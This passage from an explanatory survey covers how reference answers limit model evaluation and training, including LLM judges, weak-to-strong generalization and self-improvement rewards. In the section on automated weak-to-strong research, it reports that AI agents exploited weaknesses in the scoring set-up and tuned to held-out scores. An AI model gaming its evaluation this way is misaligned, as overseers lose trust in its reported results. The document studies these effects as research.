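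The experiment counts it as a success when the judge follows a false gold answer. That is reasonable if the judge's job is only to apply the key, for instance because the facts have changed since the judge was trained, but it is the wrong standard for testing whether a model's answers are more accurate than the key.

The accuracy figures average the rate at which the judge accepts the false answer and the rate at which it rejects the true one. GPT-5 averaged 95.3% on SciQ, so it must have rejected the true answer at least 90.6% of the time. As a judge, it would give almost no credit to a model that was right where the key was wrong. Llama-3.3-70B scored much lower, at 36.2%, but by the same calculation it must have accepted the true answer at least 27.6% of the time.

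However, a judge that overrides a false key may still reject the true answer. A judge that rejected everything would score exactly 50% after a swap, because the scoring would count its rejections of true answers as right and its rejections of false ones as wrong. GPT-4o's 49.8% is consistent with this, and *Judging Against the Reference* found that the loss came especially from judges rejecting answers that matched the false reference.

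Whether a judge overrides the key also depends on the topic. Judges lost more accuracy when the false answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and more on stable facts than on fast-changing ones. Suppose a key has 50 errors about settled science and 50 about recent events, and a judge credits the true answer in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second. A model that answers only the science questions correctly gets 30 points, while a model that answers only the recent-events questions correctly gets 5, even though both are equally accurate.

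The judges also missed mistakes they shared. When the researchers replaced the gold answer with the judge's own wrong answer, the judge graded about as accurately as it had with the true one. A judge that overrides the reference can therefore correct only errors it does not make itself.

Real errors in answer keys probably resemble plausible swaps more than random ones, since the people who write keys rarely name someone from the wrong profession. When the swap was plausible, even the older judges followed the false key more often than not. As judges get better at following instructions, they will apply a wrong key more consistently, which makes scores easier to interpret but doesn't raise the ceiling that wrong keys put on scores.

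### Letting a judge dispute the key

An alternative is to have one model check the key before another uses it. *From Small to Large* (2026) did this for a set of medical questions that 12 models had answered. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 keys: 445 for questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 for questions that all 12 models missed, and 60 for questions chosen at random from those that all 12 got right. It was not given the models' answers or the group each question came from. It chose its own answer before rating the key.

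A second reviewer, told to defend the answer key, re-examined each complaint and upheld 125 of 136. Dropping those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two or three percentage points but hardly changed the ranking. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro had been tied at 86.83%, and Flash moved slightly ahead, with 89.87% to Pro's 89.56%.

Among the questions that divided the leading models, the auditor and reviewer rejected 60 answer keys. Only four were plainly wrong and two were outdated. Another 15 had an equally defensible alternative, and 39 belonged to ambiguous or flawed questions. A new key would not fix most of these questions, so it made sense to drop them.

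On 94 of the questions that every model missed, at least eight models gave the same answer. The auditor upheld the complaint against the key in 59 of these and kept the key in the other 35, so it did not just repeat the majority view. But the auditor is also a language model and may share the other models' misconceptions. If it drops a sound question by mistake, a better model loses a chance to show that it is better. Rewriting the key would be more harmful, because the better model would then lose a point for a correct answer.

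Telling a reviewer to argue the other side may not be much of a safeguard. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing the models documents with evidence against their answer worked better, reversing 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Most of the wrong answers still did not change, but outside evidence can at least distinguish wrong answers from right ones, which more votes from the same models cannot do.

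### Judges without a gold answer

A judge without a key has to use its own answers as the key, including the wrong ones. The formula for shared errors on two-choice questions shows how much this can affect scores. If the judge and two models are each 80% accurate, a model whose errors are independent of the judge's gets a score of 68%, while a model that is wrong together with the judge on 15% of the questions gets 90%.

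Earlier research found that judges can favor their own output, a bias called self-preference. Goel and colleagues showed in *Great Models Think Alike* (2025) that judges also favor models similar to themselves. They measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what would be expected by chance given the models' accuracy. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so the bias could grow as people come to depend more on judges.

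A gold answer can leave less room for self-preference. Lelièvre and colleagues tested whether each of their three judges was more likely to accept an answer that the other two rejected when the answer came from the judge's own company. They found no meaningful self-preference. But their judges had a list of accepted answers and strict instructions, so the result does not carry over to a judge that has neither.

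The bias can return if a model writes the key. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B wrote new lists of accepted answers for 299 English word questions. The new list was identical to the old one for 61% of the questions and longer for another 28%. On questions that a model had originally failed, the new lists accepted its most common answer in 9% to 28% of cases. The rate was highest for Llama models, probably because they tend to phrase things in the same way.

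Choosing a judge from a different company, a common precaution, does not ensure that its errors will be different. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing a judge's verdicts with those of another system improved accuracy by 10.0 percentage points where their errors were least alike, and by 3.0 where they were most alike. The comparison covers only six arrangements and two judges, but it suggests choosing judges by how their errors differ rather than by company. To measure those differences, evaluators need at least some questions with answers they can trust.

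## Weak-to-strong training: measuring a student that should surpass its teacher

Developers also use references to train models. A supervisor, usually a person, labels many examples, and training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. If the model could outperform the supervisor, these labels cause the same problem as a flawed answer key, because a model that matched every label would repeat all the supervisor's mistakes.

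In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether a model can surpass the supervisor that labeled its training data. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for that situation, they had a small language model supervise a large one.

### The experiment and its score

Each experiment involves three models:

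1. **The weak supervisor.** The researchers fine-tune a small model, which means that they give an already trained model further training on a particular task. They use half of a dataset, with the correct answers. The small model then labels the other half and makes some mistakes.
2. **The strong student.** They fine-tune a large model on the small model's labels. The student never sees the correct answers.
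3. **The strong ceiling.** They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do the task with good supervision.

All three models then take a test that the researchers grade with the correct answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

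If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 1.

Burns and colleagues had a reason to expect a positive PGR. A large model has already picked up many abilities from training on text, so the labels may only need to indicate which task to do. Labels that are right 60% of the time could be enough for that. But the student could also learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes.

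Suppose that nobody had the correct answers and the weak labels were the only key. On a two-choice test, if the models' errors are independent of the supervisor's, the formula for a noisy answer key gives these scores:

| Model | True accuracy | Score against the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the supervisor | 60% | 100% |
| Student | 75% | 55% |
| Ceiling | 80% | 56% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 60% |

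The copy of the supervisor gets the top score, although it is the least useful result the training could produce. The perfect model is 25 points more accurate than the student but scores only five points higher.

### How much students imitate

Burns and colleagues used language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. When the researchers simply trained students on weak labels, the PGR was positive almost everywhere, but its size depended on the task:

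| Task | PGR |
|---|---|
| 22 language tests, converted to two-choice questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when supervisor and student were closer in size |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

In reward modeling, a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to the problem that motivated the research, but it also had the worst results.

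The students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' own accuracy. This is only possible if the students repeat some of the supervisors' mistakes. Suppose that the 75% student in the example agrees with the weak labels on 750 of 1,000 questions:

| | Supervisor right (600 questions) | Supervisor wrong (400 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Student agrees | 550 | 200 |
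| Student disagrees | 50 | 200 |

The student agrees with the supervisor on 92% of the questions the supervisor gets right, but on only 50% of those the supervisor gets wrong. The student corrects 200 of the supervisor's mistakes and makes 50 new ones, which explains its lead of 15 percentage points.

Burns and colleagues split agreement in the same way. Larger students agreed less with the supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn those mistakes. The researchers suggest that a model may have difficulty fitting another model's errors, at least when training data is limited.

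They then changed the training so that students would imitate less. Their "confidence loss" replaces each weak label with a mixture of that label and the student's own current answer. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write the new training target as

(1 − α) × weak label + α × student's answer

where α is usually 0.5. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student currently favors "yes", which counts as 1, the target is 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65. The weak label alone would have pushed the student toward "no", but the mixture favors "yes".

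With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with its supervisor less often, and the drop was mainly on questions where the supervisor was wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than the labels it had trained on. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

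The confidence loss strengthens whatever the student already believes, so it can also strengthen mistakes. Lang and colleagues tried it with GPT-2 as the supervisor and Qwen-14B as the student:

| Test | Supervisor's accuracy | Ceiling's accuracy | PGR, ordinary training | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 64.7% | 93.4% | 46% | 61% |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 67.2% | 89.7% | 21% | 27% |
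| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 64.9% | 89.9% | 4% | −11% |

On BoolQ the student scored 62.2%, below its supervisor. With a better supervisor, the confidence loss helped on BoolQ too, raising the PGR from 18% to 33%.

Lang and colleagues propose training the student to predict which questions it can answer correctly. It then learns from its own answers to those questions and from adjusted weak labels for the rest. The method gave the best PGR on all three tests, at 65%, 35% and 15%. But the student learns to make these predictions from other datasets that have correct answers, so the method still requires ground truth.

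These comparisons also show that PGR is more sensitive to changes in accuracy when the gap is smaller. On SciQ, GPT-2 is 28.7 points below the ceiling, so one more point of student accuracy raises PGR by 3.5 points. The better supervisor is only 9.6 points below the ceiling, so the same improvement raises it by 10.4. When the gap is small, a few test questions can change PGR considerably.

### Choosing when to stop training

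During training, developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, and normally choose the one that does best on labeled examples they have set aside. If those labels come from a weak supervisor, this procedure can select the wrong checkpoint.

Take the 60% supervisor again and two checkpoints of a student on a two-choice test:

| Checkpoint | True accuracy | Wrong together with the supervisor | Agreement with the weak labels | PGR |
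|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 77% | 15% of questions | 67% | 0.85 |
| Late | 72% | 24% of questions | 80% | 0.60 |

By the later checkpoint, the student has learned more of the supervisor's mistakes. Its accuracy has fallen but its score against the weak labels has risen, so a developer with only those labels would choose the later checkpoint.

Burns and colleagues saw this pattern when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. The student's true accuracy often rose at first, then started to fall before the student had seen every training example once. On the language tests, choosing the checkpoint by the correct answers gave a PGR about 10 points higher than choosing it by the weak labels, and about 15 points higher than using the final version. On reward modeling, choosing by the correct answers gave a PGR about 5 points higher than using the final version.

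The 10-point gap measures how much using the weak labels as the reference reduces performance. It is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, and the highest of several noisy measurements is partly luck. With the confidence loss, the gap fell to about 5 points, which fits the idea that imitation was causing it.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar effect in a simplified mathematical setting. When data was plentiful, the student reached almost zero error on new examples while it still disagreed with some of its training labels. Training it further, until it matched all the labels, raised its error to about the weak model's level.

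The amount of data can have the same effect as the length of training. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyzed a teacher and a student of the same type and size, with no early stopping. The student surpassed the teacher only when the number of weak labels was within a certain range. With too few labels, it learned too little about the task, and with too many, it reproduced the teacher's errors. More labels did help when the student's size was the limiting factor. So more weak labels may improve a student or make it worse, and evaluators cannot tell which from its agreement with those labels.

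### Why disagreement can accompany improvement

Disagreement between student and supervisor is easy to measure because evaluators don't need to know the correct answers. If disagreement reliably indicated improvement, they could use it where they have no ground truth.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions it does. Their theorem concerns numerical predictions, and it measures every difference as an average squared error. The misfit is the difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels. The theorem states that

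student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

so the student improves on the supervisor by at least the misfit.

For example, suppose a student has to predict a quantity from two descriptions of the same object. The true value is 5, but the supervisor labels them 4 and 8. The student maps both descriptions to the same object, so it can only give one number for both. The closest it can get to the labels is 6.

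| | Squared differences | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor from the truth | 1 and 9 | 5 |
| Student from the truth | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Student from the supervisor (misfit) | 4 and 4 | 4 |

The student's error is 5 − 4 = 1. The student could not reproduce the part of the supervisor's error that differed between the two descriptions, but it learned the rest, which makes the supervisor's labels average 6 instead of 5.

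The general proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point. The student picks the point closest to the weak labels that it can reach. If the truth is also within reach, the lines from the student's point to the weak labels and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from the weak labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared lengths of those two lines.

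This argument requires that the student can represent the truth exactly and that its training finds the closest available match to the weak labels. The set of functions it can learn must also be convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. Charikar and colleagues prove a looser version for a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a limited number of examples.

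If the student can't produce the true answers, it can do worse than the supervisor with the same misfit. In the example, suppose the two descriptions refer to different objects with true values of 4 and 8, so the supervisor's labels of 4 and 8 are now exactly right. The student still answers 6 and 6, and its misfit is still 4, but its error is now 4 higher than the supervisor's.

Charikar and colleagues tested a version of this reversal by letting the better model supervise the worse one. The misfit then matched the student's loss in accuracy instead of its gain. They also found that the larger model is not always the better one. When they gave both networks little data for their initial training, the smaller one learned more useful features, and the misfit again measured a loss.

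Their simulations matched the theorem closely, but their results on real data fit it less well. In one set of experiments, models predicted molecular properties such as solubility, with eight supervisors on each of three datasets. In all 24 cases, the student's average error was larger than the simple inequality allows. For one supervisor, the inequality's upper limit on the student's error was −0.89, which is impossible because a squared error can't be negative. The actual error was 1.39. Charikar and colleagues take such negative limits as a sign that the extra error terms in the looser version are too large to ignore.

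The inequality was still useful for choosing among students. On two of the three datasets, the student with the lowest predicted limit performed best. But calculating that limit requires the supervisor's true error, which can't be measured without ground truth.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification, where a model assigns probabilities to possible answers. The guarantee covers a measure of how well those probabilities fit the truth, not the share of correct answers. It also requires an unusual training objective that reverses the roles of student and supervisor in the standard formula. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a related bound without the convexity assumption.

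On real language and image tasks, students with a larger misfit improved more, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this gap to a failure of the assumption that the student can represent the truth, since even students trained on correct answers made errors. The relationship came closer to the theory when they replaced the correct answers with the best strong model's predictions. That comparison tests the theory fairly, but it measures how close a student gets to another model rather than to the truth.

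When a student and its supervisor disagree on a two-choice question, exactly one of them is right, but the number of disagreements alone doesn't show which is right more often. In the earlier example, the student disagreed on 250 questions, correcting 200 mistakes and adding 50. If it had corrected 50 and added 200, it would have disagreed equally often but scored 15 points below its supervisor instead of 15 points above.

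In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove a formal version of this for students that learn by a linear rule. They construct two worlds with identical inputs, weak labels and trained students, where only the hidden truth differs. Training on one supervisor's labels reduces the squared error by 3 in one world and increases it by 1 in the other. Without any correct labels, every procedure for telling whether training helped must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, even with unlimited unlabeled data. A limited number of correct labels can show whether training helped, and Li and Cai calculate how many are needed.

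### When the supervisor is out of its depth

Burns and colleagues drew the supervisor's training data and the student's from the same source, but human experts often have to label less familiar material. A radiologist used to one type of scanner, for instance, may misread images from another.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones, which made its labels less reliable. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the stronger student trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor, so the PGR was negative.

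Their remedy, called RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns during training how much weight to give each. It starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree. On unfamiliar data, it outperformed the best alternatives by more than 30%, and it usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor. But like the majority vote among chess players, it depends on the supervisors making different mistakes.

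*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies ordinary training on weak labels and label refinement, in which the strong model is given the weak model's answers and generates new ones to train on. In the paper's mathematical model, neither method converges to the right answer, even with unlimited data. This result is consistent with the theorem of Charikar and colleagues because the weak labels here contain a bias that the student can learn, so fitting the labels does not filter it out.

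Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that does converge to the right answer, but they consider it impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In a small experiment with school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained no reasoning ability from training on weak models' answers. Training on refined answers also worked less well than training on answers from a more capable model.

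### Automating the search for better methods

PGR reduces the success of a training method to one number, so researchers can hand the search for better methods to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave this task to nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and shared their findings. Each could submit a student's predictions to a server, which held the correct answers and returned a PGR.

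The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison with people is uneven because the human researchers tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and spent far more hours working. It still shows that the existing methods left much room for improvement.

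The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so their 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test. Burns and colleagues had called it "cheating" to use the correct answers to choose one checkpoint, and the agents used feedback from the correct answers to choose entire methods. The test included examples from datasets that the student had not trained on, but the agents received scores on those too. Wen and colleagues report that the agents also exploited weaknesses in the scoring set-up.

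A fairer test is whether the methods work on new tasks. The researchers applied two of them to checking mathematical solutions and computer code, and allowed only changes to numerical settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, these were the results:

| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best | – | 0.75 | Made performance worse |

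The best method still scored about twice as high on code as the human researchers' best method. The second-best method relied heavily on the student's abilities before any training, and the student was much worse at judging code than mathematics.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic offered to the public. It works by correcting the weak labels before training:

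1. Ask the strong model, before any fine-tuning, which reply it prefers, using several differently worded prompts.
2. Estimate how reliable the supervisor's label is for each example.
3. Combine the two into a new probability for each answer.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, and a supervisor that is right 60% of the time chooses B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A is

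(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

so the corrected label still favors A. If the supervisor were right 80% of the time, the probability would fall to 0.37 and the label would favor B.

On Sonnet 4, the method improved the score on held-out data by half a point, which was within the noise. The strong model's preferences between replies were too slight to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences too simply, since they tried only a one-word choice between A and B. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the full report gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, well below the best method's 0.97. The production test therefore provides little evidence about the best method.

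Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents develop methods on several datasets and then testing those methods on entirely new datasets. With only one dataset, a high PGR may just mean that the method suits that dataset and that pair of models.

### What a PGR of 1 would mean

PGR compares the student with its supervisor, not with the strong model before training. Suppose the strong model gets 70% with a simple prompt, the supervisor gets 60%, and the ceiling is 80%. If the student ends up at 68%, its PGR is 0.4, even though training lowered its accuracy from 70% to 68%. In some of Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. Evaluators therefore need to report the untrained model's accuracy as well.

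At the other end of the scale, the ceiling is a kind of reference. It is the result of one way of training the strong model on one set of labels, though Burns and colleagues describe it as intuitively representing everything the model knows. If a better training method raised the ceiling from 80% to 90%, the 75% student's PGR would drop from 0.75 to 0.5 with no change in the student. In the reward-modeling experiments, Burns and colleagues gave some students extra training on the text of chatbot conversations. The extra training also improved models trained on the correct labels, so they raised the ceiling to match. Even with the higher ceiling, the extra training added 10 to 20 points of PGR.

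The formula doesn't cap PGR at 1, so a student can surpass the ceiling, which makes the ceiling a baseline rather than a target. But all three accuracies still measure only agreement with the test's answer key. In reward modeling, the "correct" answers are human raters' choices, so the ceiling is a model that has learned to predict those choices.

If the key's errors are unrelated to the models' errors, they barely change PGR. With a two-choice key that is 90% right, accuracies of 60%, 75% and 80% are measured as 58%, 70% and 74%, and the PGR is still 0.75. However, the ceiling model is usually trained on labels from the same source as the key. If it has learned the systematic mistakes in those labels, repeating them raises its score, and a student that avoids them appears to have recovered less of the gap.

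The most serious limitation is that PGR requires ground truth. Researchers can calculate PGR because they hide answers they already have. For a task that no person can do or check, they would have no correct labels for training the ceiling model or for measuring its accuracy or the student's. PGR can therefore help researchers choose a training method on tasks with known answers, but they then have to assume that the method will work equally well where the answers are unknown.

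Burns and colleagues explain why weak-to-strong training may work less well for abilities beyond those of any person. Many of their test questions resemble material that people have discussed online, so the strong models may have seen similar questions and answers in their earlier training. Superhuman abilities would not appear in such text and might be harder to bring out. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a vision model that had never trained on labeled images. The student still did much better than AlexNet, so a student can sometimes surpass its teacher without direct exposure to the answers.

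The other reason is that people's mistakes may be easier to imitate than a small model's. Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, including common misconceptions, so they can often predict what a person would say. They have had much less training in predicting the errors of a particular small model. So the finding that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes may not hold when the supervisors are human. Burns and colleagues suggest testing this by having people with limited knowledge, such as third graders, label the training data for a strong model.

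## Self-improvement: rewards built from reference answers and rewards without them

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor provides the labels. A model can also learn from its own output. In a self-improvement loop, the model generates several answers to a question, each answer receives a score, called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then generates the next batch. Most of these loops use reinforcement learning, which trains a model to increase its reward.

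The reward is often the only measurement developers have at every training step. It may rise only because the model is trained to increase it, as with metric interference in translation, so developers need a second measurement to show real improvement.

### Learning to write like the dataset

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, built a loop around a fixed set of prompts with example answers. Their method, SPIN, repeats three steps:

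1. The current model answers each prompt.
2. A copy of the model learns to make the dataset's answer more likely and the current model's answer less likely.
3. The copy becomes the current model.

Let x be the prompt, y the dataset's answer and y′ the model's own. The copy's training minimizes the average of

ℓ( λ log [p_new(y|x) / p_old(y|x)] − λ log [p_new(y′|x) / p_old(y′|x)] )

where ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)) and λ is a constant. The first term measures how much the copy has raised the probability of the dataset's answer, and the second does the same for the model's own answer. The loss falls as the first term pulls ahead of the second. In Go, the rules decide which copy of a program wins, but in SPIN the dataset's answer always wins.

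Training stops when the model's responses have the same distribution as the dataset's. Because y and y′ then come from the same distribution, the two terms are equal on average, however the copy's weights change. Since ℓ is convex, the average loss is at least ℓ(0) = log 2. Leaving the model unchanged already gives log 2, so no change can lower the loss.

Chen and colleagues also derive what an ideal round of training does:

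p_new(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x) × [p_data(y|x) / p_old(y|x)]^(1/λ)

Suppose the dataset answers a certain type of question correctly 70% of the time, and λ = 2. This is how often two models, one worse than the dataset and one better, would give the right answer:

| Round | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 90% |
| 1 | 56% | 82% |
| 2 | 63% | 77% |
| 3 | 67% | 73% |

Both models approach 70%, so SPIN improves the weaker model and damages the stronger one.

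In the experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about one point together. SPIN did not train on the tests' answer keys, so the higher scores are independent evidence of improvement. The shrinking gains fit the theory, but training could also have stalled before the model matched the dataset.

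Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits how good the model can become. Their dataset consists of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so in their experiment the limit was another chatbot's performance.

### Rewarding similarity to a reference

SPIN compares the dataset's answers with the model's as a group. Other methods give each answer its own reward. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used the word-overlap metric BLEU:

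reward = BLEU(answer, reference)

They first checked whether BLEU agreed with people's choices between two chatbot replies. With five references written by language models, it agreed 74.2% of the time. A large reward model trained on human preferences agreed 75.6% or 77.6% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Always picking the longer reply matched people's choices 65.1% of the time. The quality of the references mattered, and with one reference from a very small model, BLEU did worse than picking the longer reply.

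The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 prompts with different rewards:

| Training | Average on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 |
| Direct imitation of the references | 40.0 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 |
| Reward model | 45.9 |
| Qwen's official chat version | 51.2 |

A language model graded all four benchmarks, so these scores don't depend on BLEU. Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as that of the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. BLEU was a poor guide in mathematics, probably because equivalent expressions can look quite different.

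For questions with a short reference answer, the reward can be the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call this method VeriFree. The model writes out its reasoning z about a question x. The researchers then insert the reference answer y* and calculate

reward = p(y* | x, z)

The probability of y* after z equals the average exact-match score the model would get if it wrote its own answer after z, because exact match gives 1 for y* and 0 for anything else. Calculating this average directly is less noisy than checking one random answer. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, VeriFree raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a separate model checked the answers during training.

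Zhou and colleagues used only reference answers shorter than seven tokens (words or pieces of words). The probability of a longer answer is the product of many token probabilities, so a single unlikely token can bring it close to zero. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead. For probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is 0.54. Raising the first to 0.05 increases the average to only 0.55, but increases the geometric mean from 0.18 to 0.32.

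They also calculate the same average without any reasoning and subtract it:

reward = average with reasoning − average without reasoning

with negative values set to 0. The model thus gets credit only for reasoning that makes the reference more likely. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on seven tests from 40.9 to 53.6, compared with 52.6 for training with a rule-based answer check.

Likelihood rewards are also limited by the reference. VeriFree's reward reaches its maximum of 1 only when the model is certain to give the reference answer. If that answer is wrong, sound reasoning that leads to the right answer 90% of the time and to the reference answer 5% of the time earns 0.05, while flawed reasoning that leads to the reference answer 80% of the time earns 0.80.

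Yu and colleagues see an advantage in partial credit, because 199 is generally a better answer than 1 when the reference is 200. But if the reference is wrong and the true answer is 1, partial credit steers the model in the wrong direction.

### Why these rewards still improve a model

A model can improve on its former self because the reward only has to rank the model's own answers. Many of these methods sample a group of answers to the same question and calculate each one's advantage:

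advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose four answers get BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.20. The average is 0.14, so training makes the last answer more likely even though 0.20 is a low score. If that answer is the best of the four, the model improves.

This works while the reference is better than everything in the group. Suppose the reference is worth 80 points out of 100, and the reward depends only on how close an answer's quality is to 80. A model choosing between answers worth 40 and 60 learns to prefer the 60. If it later produces answers worth 75 and 95, it learns to prefer the 75, because 75 is closer to 80.

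The BLEU experiment probably did not reach this later stage, since the trained model still scored below Qwen's official version. Its gains show that rewarding similarity to a reference can help a weaker model catch up, but not that it can help a model surpass the reference.

### Checking only the final answer

In mathematics, developers usually reward only the final answer:

reward = 1 if the final answer matches the key, 0 otherwise

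The model can then use any method, including one that no person has written down, because nothing compares its reasoning with a reference solution. VeriFree and RLPR also leave the reasoning free. The reference limits only the final answer, and if the reference answer is correct, no other answer can be better.

An error in the answer key does the most damage when the model tends to make the same mistake. Suppose the model samples eight answers. If none matches the wrong key, all eight get a reward of 0, every advantage is 0, and the question has no effect on training. If two match, training strengthens those two and weakens the other six, including any correct ones. Errors in the key also distort test scores most when they are correlated with the model's errors.

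The program that compares answers with the reference can also make mistakes. Yu and colleagues had people grade answers to general questions and found that a rule-based check was poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, mainly because it rejected correct answers.

### Models that grade themselves

All the rewards so far need reference answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, wanted to remove this limit, arguing that superhuman systems will need superhuman feedback. They first trained Llama 2 70B on a few thousand human examples of answering and grading. Each later round then had four steps:

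1. The model writes four answers to a new prompt.
2. It grades each answer from 0 to 5, with one point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The researchers average three gradings.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair.
4. Training makes the first answer in each pair more likely and the second less likely.

In an independent evaluation, GPT-4 compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model won 9.94% of comparisons after the initial training, 15.38% after one round of self-rewarding and 20.44% after two. Judges tend to favor models similar to themselves, which here would have helped GPT-4 Turbo. A preference for longer answers could still have inflated the gains.

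The model did not improve at mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes existing self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics.

The researchers used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop each round of training, so the loop was not entirely self-contained. They report that the model being trained also became a better grader, measured by its agreement with human rankings. As with translation metrics, such agreement cannot show that the model grades better than people do.

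### Rewarding the majority answer

A model can also create its own answer key by voting. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sampled 64 answers to each question and treated the most common one as correct:

reward = 1 if the answer matches the majority answer, 0 otherwise

They trained models directly on test questions without showing them the answer key, then used the key to measure the results. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

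| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (easier competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the gain there is about eight more correct answers. The results on MATH-500 came close to those from training on the true answers. The model also improved on tests whose questions it had not trained on.

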